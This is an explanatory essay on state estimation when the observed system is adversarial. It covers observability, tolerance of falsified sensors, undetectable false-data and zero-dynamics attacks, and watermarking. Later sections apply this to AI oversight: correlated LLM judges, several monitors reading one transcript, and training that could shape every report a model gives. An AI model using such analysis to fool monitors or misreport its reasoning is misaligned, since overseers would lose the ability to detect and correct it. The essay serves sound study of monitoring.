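# State estimation when the observed system is strategic or deceptive

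## What does state estimation assume about the system it watches?

State estimation is the part of control theory that reconstructs a system's internal state from measurements of its behaviour. For instance, people tracking an aircraft can use radar measurements of its position to estimate its velocity. Luenberger (1964), in *Observing the State of a Linear System*, pointed out that much of control theory assumed that a system's full internal state could be measured, although in practice engineers can often measure only a few outputs. He showed that for a linear system they can reconstruct the rest from the record of inputs and outputs.

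State estimation theory developed around radio signals, missiles and machinery, which have no stake in what an estimator concludes about them. Textbooks seldom list this among their assumptions, but it is implicit, mostly in a few lines about noise.

Some vocabulary first. The *state* is the set of variables inside a system that, with its inputs, determine its future behaviour. A *measurement*, or output, is what the estimator receives from the system. The *estimator* is the algorithm that infers the state from the measurements (control theory also calls it an observer), and the *overseer* is the person or institution that uses the estimate to decide whether to trust or correct the system. A *model* ties state and measurement together. In the simplest case it consists of two equations:

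x(t+1) = Ax(t)

y(t) = Cx(t)

Here x(t) is the list of n state variables at step t, and the matrix A determines how they change from one step to the next. The list y(t) contains the p measurements, and the matrix C specifies which combinations of the state variables the sensors measure. Real systems also have inputs, such as a throttle, but the equations omit them because an estimator with a record of the inputs can subtract their effect.

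The state of a cart rolling along a straight track at constant speed has two entries, position and velocity. At each step the position increases by the velocity and the velocity stays the same, so A = [[1,1],[0,1]]. C = [1,0] if the only sensor measures position, and C = [0,1] if it measures velocity.

### When the measurements determine the state

A system is *observable* if different initial states always produce different measurements, so that the state can be recovered. The cart is observable with a position sensor, because the first reading is its initial position and the second reading minus the first is its velocity. It is not observable with only a velocity sensor, because a cart that starts at 10 metres and one that starts at 500 metres both give a reading of 3 at every step if they move 3 metres a step.

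Larger systems need a mechanical test. Since x(t) is A applied t times to the initial state, the readings are Cx(0), CAx(0), CA²x(0) and so on. Each gives a linear equation in the same n unknowns, the entries of x(0). The test stacks the matrices C, CA, CA² and so on, up to CA to the power n−1, into one tall matrix. Higher powers of A are combinations of the lower ones, so they add no new equations. The rank of the tall matrix is the number of independent equations it contains, and if the rank is n, the equations determine every unknown. *New Results in Linear Filtering and Prediction Theory* (Kalman and Bucy, 1961) gives this condition for systems whose matrices do not change with time.

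For the cart with a position sensor, C = [1,0] and CA = [1,1]. These rows are independent, so the rank is 2 and both position and velocity can be recovered. With the velocity sensor, C and CA are both [0,1], so the rank is 1 and position can't be recovered. Taking more measurements doesn't help, because every later row is the same. The result depends on A as much as on C, since velocity can be recovered from position measurements only because it affects position at each step.

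*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) explains that if the rank is below n, there is some nonzero vector z for which Cz, CAz and all the later products are zero. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2010) note that adding such a vector to any initial state does not change the output, so nobody could deduce from the output which of the two states the system started in. For the velocity sensor, z is (1,0), a pure shift in position.

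### Correcting a running estimate

Solving a stack of equations works on paper. In practice engineers run an estimator alongside the system and correct it as readings arrive. Luenberger's observer is a copy of the model with one extra term:

x̂(t+1) = Ax̂(t) + L(y(t) − Cx̂(t))

The hat marks an estimate. The bracketed term is the *residual*, the difference between the actual and predicted measurements. The gain matrix L determines how much the residual changes each entry of the estimate.

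Subtracting this equation from the true one shows that each step multiplies the estimation error by the matrix A − LC. The designer chooses L so that repeated multiplication shrinks the error to zero, and observability guarantees that such an L exists. For the cart with a position sensor, L = (2,1) gives A − LC = [[−1,1],[−1,1]]. The square of this matrix is zero, so any initial error disappears after two steps.

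Suppose the cart starts at position 10 with velocity 3, and the estimator, with no information about either, starts with both at zero. The first reading is 10, so the residual is 10 and the estimate jumps to position 20, velocity 10. The cart is now at 13, so the position estimate is too high by 7. The next residual is therefore 13 − 20 = −7, which brings the estimate to position 16, velocity 3. Both values are now correct, and the residual is zero from then on.

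This design is good only if the sensor is perfect. If each reading has a small random error of variance σ², then with L = (2,1) the error in the estimated position has variance 5σ². A smaller gain would average the noise over many readings, but the estimate would take longer to converge.

### The Kalman filter and its bargain with noise

Kalman (1960), in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*, gave a rule for setting the gain in systems that move in discrete steps, and a year later Kalman and Bucy did the same for continuous time. Like Luenberger's observer, their filter runs a copy of the model and corrects it with the residual. But it also tracks how uncertain its estimate is, and at every moment it sets the gain from that uncertainty and the known noisiness of the sensor.

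Suppose the model predicts that the cart is at 16 and the sensor reads 21. If the prediction has an error variance of 4 and the sensor an error variance of 1, the reading gets a weight of 4/(4+1) = 0.8, and the new estimate is 20. If the variances were swapped, the weight would be 0.2 and the estimate 17. The velocity estimate also rises, because a cart that is further along than predicted has probably been moving faster than estimated.

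With this rule, the filter has the smallest expected squared error of any estimator that is linear in the measurements. If the noise is Gaussian (follows a bell curve), no nonlinear estimator does better. Kalman and Bucy state the conditions the proof needs. The disturbances to the system and the errors in the sensor must be random, have a mean of zero, and be independent of each other. Both must also be white, meaning that the value at one moment carries no information about the value at the next, and the designer must know their variances.

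Zero-mean, white and independent sensor noise is an ordinary engineering idealisation, but it is a rather strong assumption about the character of the observed system. Zero mean implies that the sensor has no consistent bias, whiteness that its errors follow no pattern over time, and independence that its errors are unrelated to what the system does. A party that wanted to mislead the estimator would violate all three assumptions, because it would choose each error based on the true state and what it wanted the estimator to conclude.

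Other versions of the theory assume less about probabilities but still assume that nothing is trying to mislead the estimator. Boyd (2012), in *Observability and state estimation*, teaches Stanford students to treat the matrices as known and the noise as unknown, but either described statistically or assumed to be small. Robust control, which designs for imperfect models, usually treats disturbances as natural and bounded. Fawzi and colleagues object that these assumptions fail when there is an attacker, who follows no probability distribution and has no reason to keep the falsification small.

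### A constant lie

Even an unsophisticated attacker can cause this damage. In the same cart example, with gain L = (2,1), the attacker could add a constant offset of b = 5 to every position reading from step 3 onward.

| Step | True position | Reading | Estimated position | Estimated velocity | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 13 | 13 | 20 | 10 | −7 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 3 | 0 |
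| 3 | 19 | 24 | 19 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 22 | 27 | 32 | 8 | −5 |
| 5 | 25 | 30 | 30 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 28 | 33 | 33 | 3 | 0 |

The residual is nonzero for two steps and then returns to zero. The velocity estimate is correct again, but the position estimate stays wrong by exactly 5 for as long as the offset lasts, and the residual gives no sign of this error.

No better choice of gain would have helped. From step 3 onward, an untampered sensor on a cart 5 metres further along would give the same readings. Any gain that makes the error die away will therefore make the estimate converge to that cart's state. The shift is (5,0), a multiple of the vector that the velocity sensor could not detect. The position sensor can detect such a change of position, but here someone has forged it.

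An alert overseer might have caught the flicker in the residuals, but it is poor evidence of a lie, because a real bump that knocked the cart 5 metres forward at step 3 would have left the same residuals, 5 and then −5. A patient falsifier can also make the flicker smaller. If the falsifier raises the offset by 0.1 a step for fifty steps, the residual is 0.1 once at the beginning and −0.1 once at the end, with zeros between, and any realistic sensor noise would hide that. If the offset was there from the first reading, the residuals show only the usual settling from a bad initial guess.

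This weakness is known to engineers who look for broken components, usually by comparing sensor readings with a model and raising an alarm when the difference, called the residual, departs from zero. Nyberg, in *Criterions for detectability and strong detectability of faults in linear systems*, calls a fault detectable if one can construct a signal that responds to it and ignores all disturbances, and strongly detectable if the signal can also be made to keep responding to a constant fault. The cart's offset is detectable but not strongly detectable, because its effect on the signal fades.

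Treating the offset as one more unknown does not let the estimator recover it. The state then has three entries, position, velocity and offset, and the sensor measures the sum of position and offset, so C = [1,0,1]. The rank test gives CA = [1,1,1] and CA² = [1,2,1], and only two of the three rows C, CA and CA² are independent. The estimator can recover the velocity and the sum, but it cannot separate position from offset. Adding a velocity sensor does not help, because the estimator can already recover velocity. Adding an honest second position sensor raises the rank to 3, but only if the designer already knows which of the two sensors may be false.

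The Kalman filter does no better, and its stated uncertainty is falsely reassuring. The filter computes this uncertainty from the model and the assumed noise variances, not from the measurements, so every value could be calculated before the first reading arrives. The offset therefore shifts the estimate but leaves the stated margin of error as narrow as it would have been with an honest sensor.

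Independent knowledge of the state can make a constant sensor offset detectable. In one of Kalman and Bucy's own examples, which is close to the cart, a particle leaves the origin with a fixed but unknown velocity, and a noisy sensor measures its position. The designer knows where the particle started without relying on the sensor, so the filter in effect fits a straight line through the origin to the readings. An offset b puts the readings on a line that misses the origin by b, and no choice of velocity removes the misfit. After a long run, the position estimate is off by 1.5b and the residual settles near −b/2. The estimate is worse than the cart's, but an overseer who averages the residuals can now tell that something is wrong.

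Observability assumes honest measurements. *Secure state-estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Tabuada and Shoukry, 2019) describes observability in terms of error correction, as an estimator's ability to recover the system's state when the number of falsified sensors is zero.

The assumption of indifference can fail partly or completely. An attacker may control only some of the sensors, in which case the estimator can still check them against each other, as long as not too many are false. Or the measurements may come from a source with its own objective, as when a firm reports its emissions to the regulator that will fine it. In the extreme case, the observed system may shape everything that anyone sees of it, leaving no unaffected reading to compare with the rest.

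People who oversee AI models face the same kind of estimation problem, because they must infer what a model knows or is aiming at from its answers and readings of its internal activity. If the model's training or objectives can shape that evidence, a clean monitoring record may show only that the overseer's estimate agrees with the evidence, as it did for the cart.

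## How many falsified sensors can an estimator tolerate?

The estimator in the cart example had one position sensor and nothing to check it against. With several sensors it can compare readings, and recovering the state when an attacker has falsified some of them is called *secure state estimation*. Fawzi and colleagues model the attack by adding one term to the measurement equation:

y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t)

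The list e(t) has one entry for each sensor. The entry is zero if the sensor is uncompromised. If an attacker controls the sensor, the entry can be any number and can change in any way from one step to the next. The only restrictions are that at most q of the p sensors are compromised and that the compromised set stays the same over the period the estimator uses. An attack of this kind is called a *sparse attack*. The estimator is given q but not the identities of the compromised sensors. Fawzi and colleagues defend the fixed set by arguing that taking over a sensor is slow compared with running the estimator, and that an attacker who has captured one has no reason to give it up. The model also covers tampering with the link between an uncompromised sensor and the estimator.

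Some limit of this kind is unavoidable because the unknowns outnumber the equations, as Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sparsity in control problems*. Over T steps, p sensors give pT equations, but the unknowns are the n entries of the state plus pT possible falsifications. Using another sensor or waiting longer adds as many unknowns as equations. Even knowing that every falsification is a constant offset may not help, as the cart example showed. The same ambiguity arises in any system where A has an eigenvalue of 1, meaning that some nonzero state stays the same from step to step.

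### The 2q condition

Let z be the difference between two distinct initial states. This difference *shows up* in a sensor if the two states would give different honest readings there at some step, so that at least one of Cz, CAz and the later products has a nonzero entry for that sensor. Fawzi and colleagues prove that an estimator can recover every initial state exactly, under every attack on q sensors, if and only if every nonzero z shows up in more than 2q sensors. With q = 0, this condition is ordinary observability.

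To see why 2q is the limit, suppose two states a and b differ by some z that affects the readings of at most 2q sensors. Split those sensors into two groups, G and H, with at most q in each. The true state might be a, with an attacker making G report what b would produce, or it might be b, with an attacker making H report what a would produce. In both cases, the estimator receives b's readings from G, a's readings from H, and readings from all the other sensors that fit both states equally well. Both cases involve at most q falsified sensors, so no algorithm can tell which state is the true one.

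Conversely, if every difference between states shows up in more than 2q sensors, two different states cannot both explain the data with at most q falsified sensors each. A sensor that is honest in both explanations would give the same readings for both states, so their difference could show up only in sensors that are falsified in at least one explanation, and there are at most 2q of those.

Chong, Wakaiki and Hespanha, in *Observability of linear systems under adversarial attacks*, reached the same limit for continuous time without knowing of the earlier work. They showed that p must exceed 2q and that the system must remain observable from every choice of p − 2q sensors. They had expected to need more than q sensors, since otherwise every reading might be false, and found it "somewhat unexpected" that they needed more than 2q. The length of the observation interval makes no difference in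 continuous time, and in discrete time observing for more than n steps does not help.

### Position sensors on the cart

Any one position sensor is enough to recover the cart's state, so two different states produce different readings at every sensor. The condition therefore becomes p > 2q. An estimator with three sensors can tolerate one falsified sensor, and an estimator with five can tolerate two.

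Suppose the cart starts at 10 and moves 3 metres a step, and an attacker makes one of three sensors read 10, 14, 18. The other two read 10, 13, 16. These readings fit a speed of 3 if one sensor is false and a speed of 4 if two are, so an estimator that allows for one falsified sensor correctly concludes that the speed is 3. If the attacker instead makes two sensors read 10, 14, 18, the estimator wrongly concludes that the speed is 4 and that the unaltered sensor is the false one. The attacker could make it infer any other starting point and speed in the same way.

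The number of falsified sensors a system can tolerate depends on how many sensors reveal the least visible difference between states, not on the total number of sensors. Adding three velocity sensors to the three position sensors makes six, but a shift in position alone still shows up in only three, so the system still tolerates only one falsified sensor. The power network model that Fawzi and colleagues use in their simulations is a more extreme case. Only one of its 35 sensors directly measures a generator's rotor angle, and without that sensor the system is unobservable. Some difference between states therefore shows up only in that sensor, so the network isn't guaranteed to tolerate even one arbitrarily falsified sensor.

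This seems to conflict with another of their results, that for almost all matrices A and C the tolerable number reaches its maximum, just below p/2. But "almost all" refers to matrices with no special structure, and real systems have plenty of it, such as the exact zero that means a velocity sensor gives no information about position.

A designer can sometimes change the system's structure so that the estimator tolerates more falsified sensors. Fawzi and colleagues show that a suitable feedback controller can raise this number to its maximum while leaving the designer nearly free to choose how the system responds. For example, a controller that steers the cart towards a fixed point makes the cart's velocity depend on its position. Velocity readings then give information about position, so the estimator can tolerate two falsified sensors out of six instead of one. However, the controller needs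 access to the true state, which is realistic when the attacker can reach only the link to a distant control room.

### Detecting an attack and correcting it

Sometimes an overseer only needs to know that some readings are false, without correcting them. An attack escapes detection if the readings are exactly what an honest system would have produced from some other state. The falsification must then equal the effect on every sensor of the difference z between that state and the true one, so z can affect only sensors the attacker controls. An estimator can therefore detect every attack on q sensors exactly when every nonzero z affects more than q of the sensors. To correct every such attack, it needs every nonzero z to affect more than 2q.

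| Sensors on the cart | Falsified sensors it can detect | Falsified sensors it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 position | 0 | 0 |
| 2 position | 1 | 0 |
| 3 position | 2 | 1 |
| 4 position | 3 | 1 |
| 5 position | 4 | 2 |
| 3 position, 3 velocity | 2 | 1 |

When two of three position sensors report the same false trajectory, the third still disagrees with them, so the overseer can tell that at least one sensor is false. But if the overseer then trusts the majority, it will accept the false trajectory. An overseer that isn't sure q is at most one should raise an alarm without deciding which sensors to trust.

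### Decoders

The theorem gives the conditions for recovery but not a method. In principle, the estimator should look for the smallest set of sensors whose falsification would explain the data. Fawzi and colleagues prove that no method can correct more errors than this one. However, finding that set is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

Chong and colleagues' estimator computes a state from every group of p − q sensors, where p is the total number of sensors and q is the most that may be falsified. It compares each group's state with the states computed from its subgroups of p − 2q sensors, then accepts the group with the least disagreement. Without noise, a group of unfalsified sensors has no disagreement, so the accepted group has none either. Since any group of p − q sensors contains at least p − 2q unfalsified ones, the accepted estimate must match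 the estimate from an unfalsified subgroup. The difficulty is the number of combinations, since 20 sensors with up to five falsified give 15,504 groups and 184,756 subgroups.

A faster method, the *l1 relaxation*, minimizes the total size of the sensors' misfits instead of the number of sensors that misfit. This turns the search into a convex problem that standard software can solve. If three sensors measure the same constant, the method picks the median reading, so a false reading of a million moves the estimate no further than one just above the other two readings would.

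The l1 decoder requires a stricter condition than exact decoding. For every difference z and every set of q sensors, the total effect of z on those sensors must be smaller than its total effect on the others. Suppose five sensors measure a single unknown number, and one of them multiplies it by 10 while the others report it unchanged. Any difference in the number shows up in all five readings, so exact decoding tolerates two falsified sensors. The l1 decoder can fail with only one. If the number is 0 and an attacker makes the strong sensor read 10, the total misfit is 10 for an estimate of 0 but only 4 for an estimate of 1, so the decoder chooses 1.

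Fawzi and colleagues simulated the relaxation on a random system with 25 states and 20 sensors. It recovered the state in all 200 trials for each number of falsified sensors below six, with falsifications about 20 times as large as the state. The theoretical maximum for a system this size is normally nine. On the power network, the relaxation always recovered the state with up to four falsified sensors, and did so more than 90% of the time with up to twelve. The simulations exempted the rotor-angle sensor from attack and chose the other targets at random, so they measure performance against an average attack rather than the worst one, which a deliberate attacker would look for.

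*Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2014) avoids the relaxation by pairing a logic solver with a least-squares fit. The solver selects a set of sensors to treat as unfalsified, and the fit checks whether one state explains all their readings. If none does, the program looks for a small set of sensors whose readings conflict and adds the constraint that at least one of them is false. With five position sensors on the cart and up to two false, any two sensors that disagree form such a set, and the constraint rules out every selection that includes both. The method is exact when there is no noise.

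These small conflicts cut the number of iterations by an average factor of 50, compared with ruling out one proposal at a time. A second shortcut raised the factor to 75, although its proof requires more spare sensors than the largest of those experiments had. The small conflicts barely improve the worst case. For 60 sensors with up to 20 false, the paper's formulas give an upper limit of nearly eight quadrillion iterations with or without them. Shoukry and colleagues also report that the l1 decoder gave wrong answers in several tests, but half the sensors in those tests were false, and their own theorem shows that no method can guarantee recovery in that case. The five-sensor example above is better evidence against the relaxation.

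### What noise changes

Sensors have small errors even when no one has falsified them. If three position sensors are each accurate to within 1 metre, two unfalsified readings can differ by 2 metres, and a falsification of that size may pass as noise. A much larger one makes the false reading clearly disagree with the other two. Shoukry and colleagues prove that when the 2q condition holds, the estimation error has a limit that depends on the noise and the system but not on the attack. The limit grows if the q falsified sensors could supply nearly all the information about some difference between possible states. Chong and colleagues prove a similar result for an estimator that runs continuously.

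The attacker who raised the cart's offset by 0.1 a step would therefore fail if the cart had three sensors, because the other two readings would not rise with the false one. Shoukry and colleagues drove a simulated ground vehicle around a square while an attacker falsified one of its two wheel encoders at a time, using random noise, a jump followed by a steady drift, and a replay of old readings. The estimator identified the false encoder, and the vehicle kept to its path. The attacker did not falsify the GPS receiver, which was the vehicle's only position sensor. A constant offset in the GPS readings would have gone unnoticed, because a constant shift in position does not change the encoder readings.

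*Secure estimator design for Lur'e-type systems with nonuniformly and synchronously sampled measurements* (Gootzen and Chong, 2026) extends these guarantees to linear systems with a nonlinear element in the feedback loop, whose sensors all report at the same moments but at irregular intervals. The error bound does not depend on the attack as long as the intervals have an upper limit and, as in the earlier results, fewer than half the sensors are falsified. Gootzen and Chong demonstrate the estimator on a low-voltage power grid.

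### Do several AI monitors count as several sensors?

The theorem requires a number q of compromised sensors that the attacker cannot exceed. It does not require sensors to fail independently, but independence is the usual reason for believing that such a limit holds. If nine sensors each have an independent 10% chance of being compromised, five or more are compromised about once in 1,100 cases. If all nine run the same software and an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking it, a majority is compromised one time in ten.

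People who evaluate AI systems often use several language models as judges and treat agreement among them as evidence that a verdict is right. A judge that gives a wrong verdict corresponds to a falsified sensor, and the theorem applies whether malice or shared training caused the error. The value of the judges' agreement therefore depends on how often they are wrong together.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to 12,032. When two of the 71 models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. For the 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models that shared a developer or an architecture agreed more often in their errors. So did more accurate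 models, even after controlling for developer and architecture. Kim and colleagues note that Goel and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with a different measure of similarity.

This is a problem for anyone trying to improve a panel by choosing better models. Kim and colleagues also tested the effect on judging by using one model's answers as the key for marking the others. The judge overrated models weaker than itself because it marked wrong answers as right when they matched its own. The overrating was greater for models from the judge's own provider.

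Two studies from 2026 express the dependence as an effective number of judges. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their judgments reduces random error only as much as averaging k/(1 + (k−1)ρ) independent judges would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 in a panel of nine, making it equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate frontier models they tested, including models from different providers. In up to 28% of their comparisons, ignoring shared errors made one system look significantly better than another when an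 analysis that accounted for those errors did not.

The effective number describes averages, whereas the 2q condition depends on how many channels can be false at once. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* gives more direct evidence on this. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On those items q was nine, and the verdicts were unanimous, so there was no disagreement to reveal the error.

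Changing the type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that errors were also correlated between the two types. The study could not separate possible causes such as shared training, unstated marking conventions and disagreement among the human raters. Rater disagreement can affect any such measurement, because when a human label is wrong, every judge that gets the item right is counted as making the same mistake. Wrong labels may therefore account for some of the measured correlation.

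Even so, the figures probably understate the problem for an overseer facing a strategic system, because they come from ordinary test items that were not chosen to fool the panel. A system optimised to pass the panel would tend towards items on which every judge fails, and correlated errors make such items more common.

### One optimizer behind every channel

If a single attacker or optimisation process can shape every measurement, then q = p. Detection and correction both fail, because detection requires a difference between states to show up in more than q sensors, correction requires more than 2q, and there are only p sensors.

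If the true initial state is a and the attacker wants the estimator to infer b, adding e(t) = CA^t(b − a) to the sensor readings makes every reading equal to what an honest system starting from b would have produced. For example, if three position sensors all read 10, 14 and 18 metres at successive steps, the readings are consistent with a cart moving at 4 metres a step, and nothing in the data would reveal that all three had been falsified. Adding a fourth sensor that the attacker also controls increases both p and q by one.

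Observers can easily overcount sensors when the observed system is an AI model. Five monitors that read the same transcript are five estimators attached to one sensor. Even if their errors were independent, none of them could recover something that the transcript consistently misrepresents. A model's answer, its explanation of its reasoning and its summary of what it did are three reports, but if training rewarded a misleading account, it may have shaped all three. Readings of the model's internal activity add a sensor only to the extent that the same training has not shaped them.

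This changes if even one channel is outside the optimizer's reach and determines the state on its own. Any false state reported through the other channels would then conflict with it, and the overseer would at least see the disagreement. If the overseer also knows which channel is honest, it can recover the state from that channel and ignore the rest. If it doesn't know, an estimator that looks for the smallest set of false sensors will discard the honest channel when the other p − 1 channels agree on a single false state.

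## Which deceptions leave no trace in the measurements?

An attacker who controls enough sensors can send false values that fit the system's model exactly, although most falsifications contradict it somewhere. No detector can catch the ones that fit, because an honest system could have produced the same data. Which ones fit depends on the system's equations and on where its sensors are, so an engineer can work them out before any attack.

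### False readings that fit the model

The control centre of a power grid collects meter readings and uses them to estimate the voltage angle at each bus, a junction where lines meet. The voltage angle is the timing of the alternating voltage relative to a reference bus. Operators rely on these estimates when they decide, for instance, whether to raise a generator's output. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, examine a linear approximation that power engineers sometimes use for this task:

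z = Hx + e

Here x is the state, z is the list of meter readings and e is the list of their errors. The matrix H maps the state to the readings, as C did for the cart. The estimator takes one snapshot of the readings and uses weighted least squares to find the state x̂ that fits them best. It then raises an alarm if the residual, z − Hx̂, is longer than a threshold.

The check assumes that false readings make the residual large. Liu and colleagues showed that this assumption fails when the attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is any change it wants to make to the estimate. The falsified readings are H(x + c) + e, which is what the same meters with the same errors would have read if the state had been x + c. The estimate therefore moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual equals the old one:

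(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

An example grid has a reference bus, with voltage angle 0, and two other buses, with angles a and b. In suitable units, the power flowing along a line equals the difference between the angles at its ends, so meters on the three lines read a, b and a − b. The table compares unaltered readings with those from two attempts to raise the estimate of a by 4.

| | Honest readings | First meter altered | First and third meters altered |
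|---|---|---|---|
| Meter for a | 5.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Meter for b | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Meter for a − b | 3.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Estimate of a | 5.2 | 7.9 | 9.2 |
| Estimate of b | 2.1 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Size of each residual | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

Altering one meter makes the three readings inconsistent. Adding Hc, which here is (4, 0, 4), alters two of them, moves the estimate by exactly the intended amount, c, and leaves the residuals unchanged. A stricter threshold would not help, because if noise alone sets off the alarm 1% of the time, the alarm also sounds 1% of the time during the attack.

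The attacker needs to control only the meters that c affects. In simulations of a standard test grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that 10 meters were usually enough to give one chosen state variable a chosen false value. The other 1,112 did not help detect the attack because their readings did not depend on that variable.

The attack is harder to carry out than the algebra suggests. The attacker must know the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance and outages and which power companies normally keep inside their control centres. The attacker must also tamper with meters, which are often in guarded substations, or with their data on the way to the control centre. The linear model becomes inaccurate on large grids, so a falsification based on it may have less effect there, and an experienced operator may notice something odd. However, the attacker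 does not have to match Hc exactly, because the threshold leaves some tolerance for ordinary meter error. Liu and colleagues also analysed attacks that exploit this tolerance, and in their simulations these did more damage on large grids than on small ones.

### Hidden motion inside the system

A detector that checks each snapshot separately ignores how the system moves. If a falsified sensor shows the cart at 10 metres, then 400, then 35, the detector misses the impossible jumps because each reading is possible on its own. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) calls such detectors *static* monitors and compares them with *dynamic* monitors, which also use the equations of motion. A static monitor cannot detect tampering with the physical system itself, because the sensors report the disturbed state correctly. A dynamic monitor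 often can, and *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (2011) points out that it may also need fewer measurements.

Even a dynamic monitor has a blind spot. Pasqualetti and colleagues call an attack *undetectable* if the resulting outputs could also have come from an unattacked system that started in some other state. The attack may alter the readings, the system's motion or both. The cart's constant offset meets this definition. The monitor's design plays no part in it, because any monitor must give the same verdict on the same outputs. (The same reasoning applies to two language models that always give the same outputs.)

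When an attack on a linear system leaves no trace, the same measurements could have come from the system without an attack. Subtracting that attack-free trajectory from the attacked one leaves a motion inside the system during which every output stays at zero. Control theorists call such motions *zero dynamics*. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that an undetectable attack exists exactly when the system has zero dynamics that the attacker can drive from the points it controls.

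A small system with two state variables shows how this works. An honest sensor measures m, nothing measures h, and the attacker controls an actuator that applies the input u:

m(t+1) = 0.5m(t) + h(t) − u(t)

h(t+1) = 0.5h(t) + u(t)

If u is zero, both variables decay to zero. The system is also observable, because the first two readings determine h as m(1) − 0.5m(0). Suppose that m starts at 0 and h at 1, and that the attacker sets u equal to h at every step. In the first equation, h and u cancel, so m stays at 0. In the second equation they add, so h grows by a factor of 1.5 a step and reaches about 58 after ten steps. The sensor reads 0 throughout, as it would if the system were at rest.

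The attack also works if the system starts at rest and the estimator is given that initial state. A push of 0.001 at the actuator makes one reading wrong by 0.001, which any realistic sensor noise would hide, and the attacker can hold every later reading at exactly zero. Thirty steps later, h is above 190.

The factor of 1.5 is an *invariant zero* of the system, and its size determines how much harm the attack can do. If it were below 1, the hidden motion would die out. *Cyber-Physical Security of Vehicles* (2024), a study of attacks on a car's lateral dynamics, calls a zero-dynamics attack disruptive when the hidden motion is unstable. According to the same study, these attacks are impossible if the system is *strongly observable*, meaning that the outputs determine the state even if some inputs are unknown. The two-variable system is observable only in the ordinary sense, which assumes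 that the estimator knows every input.

The weakness is in the system, so fixing it requires changing the system or its sensors. In the example, an honest sensor on h would remove the hidden motion, because no motion could then keep both readings at zero. *Geometrical Characterization of Sensor Placement for Cone-Invariant and Multi-Agent Systems* (2021) treats sensor placement as the main defence for two classes of system. A better test on the existing outputs does not help. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) still describes zero-dynamics attacks as "perfectly stealthy" against detectors that rely on output residuals.

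Pasqualetti and colleagues also extend the 2q condition to tampering with the system itself. If an attacker can corrupt up to k state variables or sensors, a monitor can always identify the corrupted ones only if no set of up to 2k of them permits an undetectable attack. In their simulations, one undetectable attack destabilises a small power network and another lets the attacker steal water from a reservoir. They assume the worst case, an attacker who knows the system's equations and its full state at all times. Any attack that is undetectable without sensor noise remains undetectable with it, and noise also lets the attacker make the falsification look like more noise.

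Deceptions can also go undetected in systems that produce events instead of continuous readings. Zhang, Seatzu and colleagues (2019), in *State estimation under attack in partially-observed discrete event systems*, consider an operator who keeps a list of the states consistent with the events reported so far, and an attacker who can insert some events into the report and erase others. They construct an automaton containing every stealthy falsification that the attacker can keep stealthy whatever the plant does next. An engineer can inspect it to find out whether any harmful stealthy attack exists.

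The second requirement excludes many attacks that work at first. Suppose the attacker can erase a machine's "overheated" event. If an overheated machine always later produces a "cooling" event that the attacker can't erase, the operator will see cooling without overheating, which happens only under attack. The operator never detects the erasure if the machine instead carries on as though it hadn't overheated.

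### Secret test signals

Besides watching the readings, the overseer could disturb the system on purpose and check that they respond. This works well against a *replay attack*, in which the attacker records normal readings and plays them back while interfering with the system. The recorded readings may have been accurate when they were taken, so a monitor that only watches would find nothing wrong with them.

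To detect replayed recordings, the overseer can add small, secret random changes to the input, a technique known as *watermarking*. Honest readings show the system's response to the current changes, while a recording shows its response to earlier ones. Suppose the overseer pushes the system up or down at random at each step, and honest readings show clearly which way it went. Over 20 steps, the recorded responses would match all the new pushes by chance about once in a million attempts. An attacker who invents readings without knowing the pushes fails in the same way. If the sensors are noisy, the overseer needs more steps or larger pushes, and larger pushes disturb the system more.

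Watermarking does not remove the blind spot that Pasqualetti and colleagues identified. They prove that adding a secret signal to a linear system's inputs or outputs does not change whether undetectable attacks exist, and that an attacker can design such an attack without knowing the signal. The system's response to the signal adds to everything else in the output, so an attacker who adds 5 metres to the cart's live readings leaves the response to every push intact and passes the watermark check. The proof depends on responses adding in this way, so it does not settle what a test signal can achieve in a strongly nonlinear system.

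A party that can see the signal can calculate how an honest system would respond and send invented readings that contain that response. It needs an accurate model, since any error in the model would show up in the residual. Whether the signal can stay secret depends on who the deceiver is. An intruder who has tapped only the sensor link does not see the commands going to the actuators, but the observed system must receive them to respond.

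### Behaviour that stays close to what the overseer expects

A deceptive system may not need false readings. *Deception in Supervisory Control* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2019) studies an agent whose supervisor sees everything it does. The supervisor issues a *reference policy*, a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. The agent secretly wants to reach its own target with at least some chosen probability. Among the policies that achieve this, it looks for the one that most closely resembles the reference policy. The supervisor's measurements are all correct, but it has to infer which policy produced them.

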